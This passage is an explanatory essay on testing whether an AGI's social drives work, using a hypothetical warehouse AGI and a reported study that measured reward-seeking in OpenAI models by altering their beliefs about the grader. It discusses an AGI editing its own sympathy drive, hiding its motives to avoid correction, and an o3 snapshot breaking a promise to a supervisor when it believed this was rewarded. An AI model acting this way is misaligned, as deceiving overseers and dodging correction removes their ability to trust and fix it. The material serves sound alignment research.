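Both faulty systems send her the crate. They would make the same decision in every case that involved only shipping and distress, because the ratio between the two rewards is the same (6 to 0.9 and 60 to 9). They differ when the choice is about heating. A system with weak sympathy turns off the heating and lets her freeze for a trivial saving, while one that overvalues shipping leaves it on. The programmers therefore have to test sympathy against several different goals.

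Even a perfect log records only the rewards that an AGI has received, but the AGI chooses between plans using its own learned estimate of how good each would be. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes *outer alignment*, where the innate drives fire as the designer intended, from *inner alignment*, where the learned value of a plan matches the drives it would set off. The log can therefore be used to test only outer alignment.

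What people want can diverge widely from what their reward function favours. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their reward function would strongly favour, because they don't want to become addicts. Some people already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as essentially editing their own reward function to fit what they want. An AGI that found sympathy a nuisance might likewise edit its sympathy drive, and the log would look normal until it did.

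If the AGI forcibly drugged everyone in the warehouse into bliss, the log would show many sympathy rewards for happy packers, so programmers who checked only for callousness would wrongly conclude that the social drive was working well.

Behaviour becomes less reliable evidence of a system's motives as the system gets better at planning. Programmers usually fix a reinforcement-learning system by running it, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward function. Byrnes thinks this will work until a system can foresee the changes and treat them as an obstacle. From then on, an AGI with no sympathy would have good reason to act exactly like one with a lot of sympathy. The most useful tests are therefore ones that can distinguish motives that normally lead to the same behaviour.

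### A real case: changing what a model believes

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with language models from OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's work. One model might do something because its developers want it, and another might do the same thing because the grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two models apart by watching them.

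The researchers separated the motives by making the model believe that the grader and the developers disagreed:

1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, it is the reverse.
2. A language model turned each description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
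3. They trained one copy of the model on each set of documents, which described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how an AI behaved.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

Telling a model what the grader wants works badly, because capable models often recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader also failed in early trials, because models assumed everyone else wanted the same thing, so each set of documents had to put two parties in direct conflict.

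To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, on tasks where the three wanted different things. When applied to harmless questions of coding style, the method identified the right target in most tests. It did poorly with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is reasonable, but the method still has not been shown to reliably recognise a model that puts users first.

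Researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| It believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
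| It believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

Percentages are hard to compare near 0 and 100, so the researchers used log-odds for the tests of coding style, converting a rate *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gap in log-odds between the two beliefs is about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later.

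The late snapshot's honesty seems to have depended largely on what it predicted would earn a reward, although it looks very honest if one sees only the 9 percent figure. Byrnes expects much the same of a system trained from outside to follow rules. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar result. In the tests of coding style, the model's preference for the grader grew during training while its preferences among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

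The evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training a model on false documents may also change more than the intended belief. Both early copies broke promises less often than before, probably because the documents kept mentioning honesty. The method also doesn't distinguish between pursuing high scores for their own sake and pursuing them to protect some other goal.

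The same design could reveal that a polite AGI lacks a sympathy drive. Programmers could teach one copy of the warehouse AGI that packers dread heavy crates and that managers reward sending them, and teach another copy the opposite on both points. They would have to add to the documents that unhappy packers work just as fast, or the AGI might spare them to keep output up. An AGI with working sympathy should follow the packers' feelings, while one that only wants rewards should follow the managers. If it followed the managers, the programmers would know that sympathy wasn't guiding its choice, but they would still need the other tests to find out why.

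Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) used a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features, and amplified those linked to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism in Llama-3.3-70B. The model became far more callous and exploitative, but it could still work out what people were feeling as well as before. A test of whether an AI understands emotions could therefore miss a severe change in how it treats people. The experiment shows one way to make a model callous, but ordinary training might produce callousness differently.

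### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Programmers have a big advantage over psychologists because they can read the reward code. In an AGI, the friend-or-enemy setting could be a single labelled number. But Byrnes's own design would make the code less readable than that, because a sympathy drive has to respond to concepts like "she is in pain", which the AGI learns for itself. He leans towards having programmers search the trained system for the right concepts and label them. If they label the wrong one, the log will show that the packer is content when she isn't.

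The labels can also go out of date. If programmers keep correcting them, a capable AGI may eventually find situations where a person is labeled "happy" but is not. If the programmers stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did. Byrnes considers both options bad and tentatively prefers to keep correcting the labels.

An AGI has no childhood, but it does have a training history. Byrnes compares genes to source code and an adult's character to a trained system. On that comparison, a missing drive resembles the inherited route to callousness, and a drive that the AGI has learned to evade resembles the acquired one. The resemblance is loose, because evasion would require no equivalent of abuse, only that sympathy is unpleasant and that the AGI can avoid it. Anxiety would not help to tell the two faults apart either, since an AGI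 need not have any.

Experiments on AGIs could settle questions about the origins of callousness that twin studies can't. Programmers could train a hundred copies of the same code on different experiences, or a hundred versions of the code on the same experiences. Heritability among the identical copies would be zero, because no difference between them could come from the code, but if all hundred were callous, the code might still be the reason.

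Today's language models are poor stand-ins for such a system. They have no sympathy drive to switch off or log, and much of their considerate behaviour probably comes from human writing. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues therefore shows that researchers can separate two motives in a real AI, but it provides little evidence of how often a brain-like AGI would have either. The technique also might not work on a brain-like AGI, because the AGI would keep learning from experience. If its programmers had taught it that packers enjoy lifting heavy crates, it might learn after a week in the warehouse that they don't.
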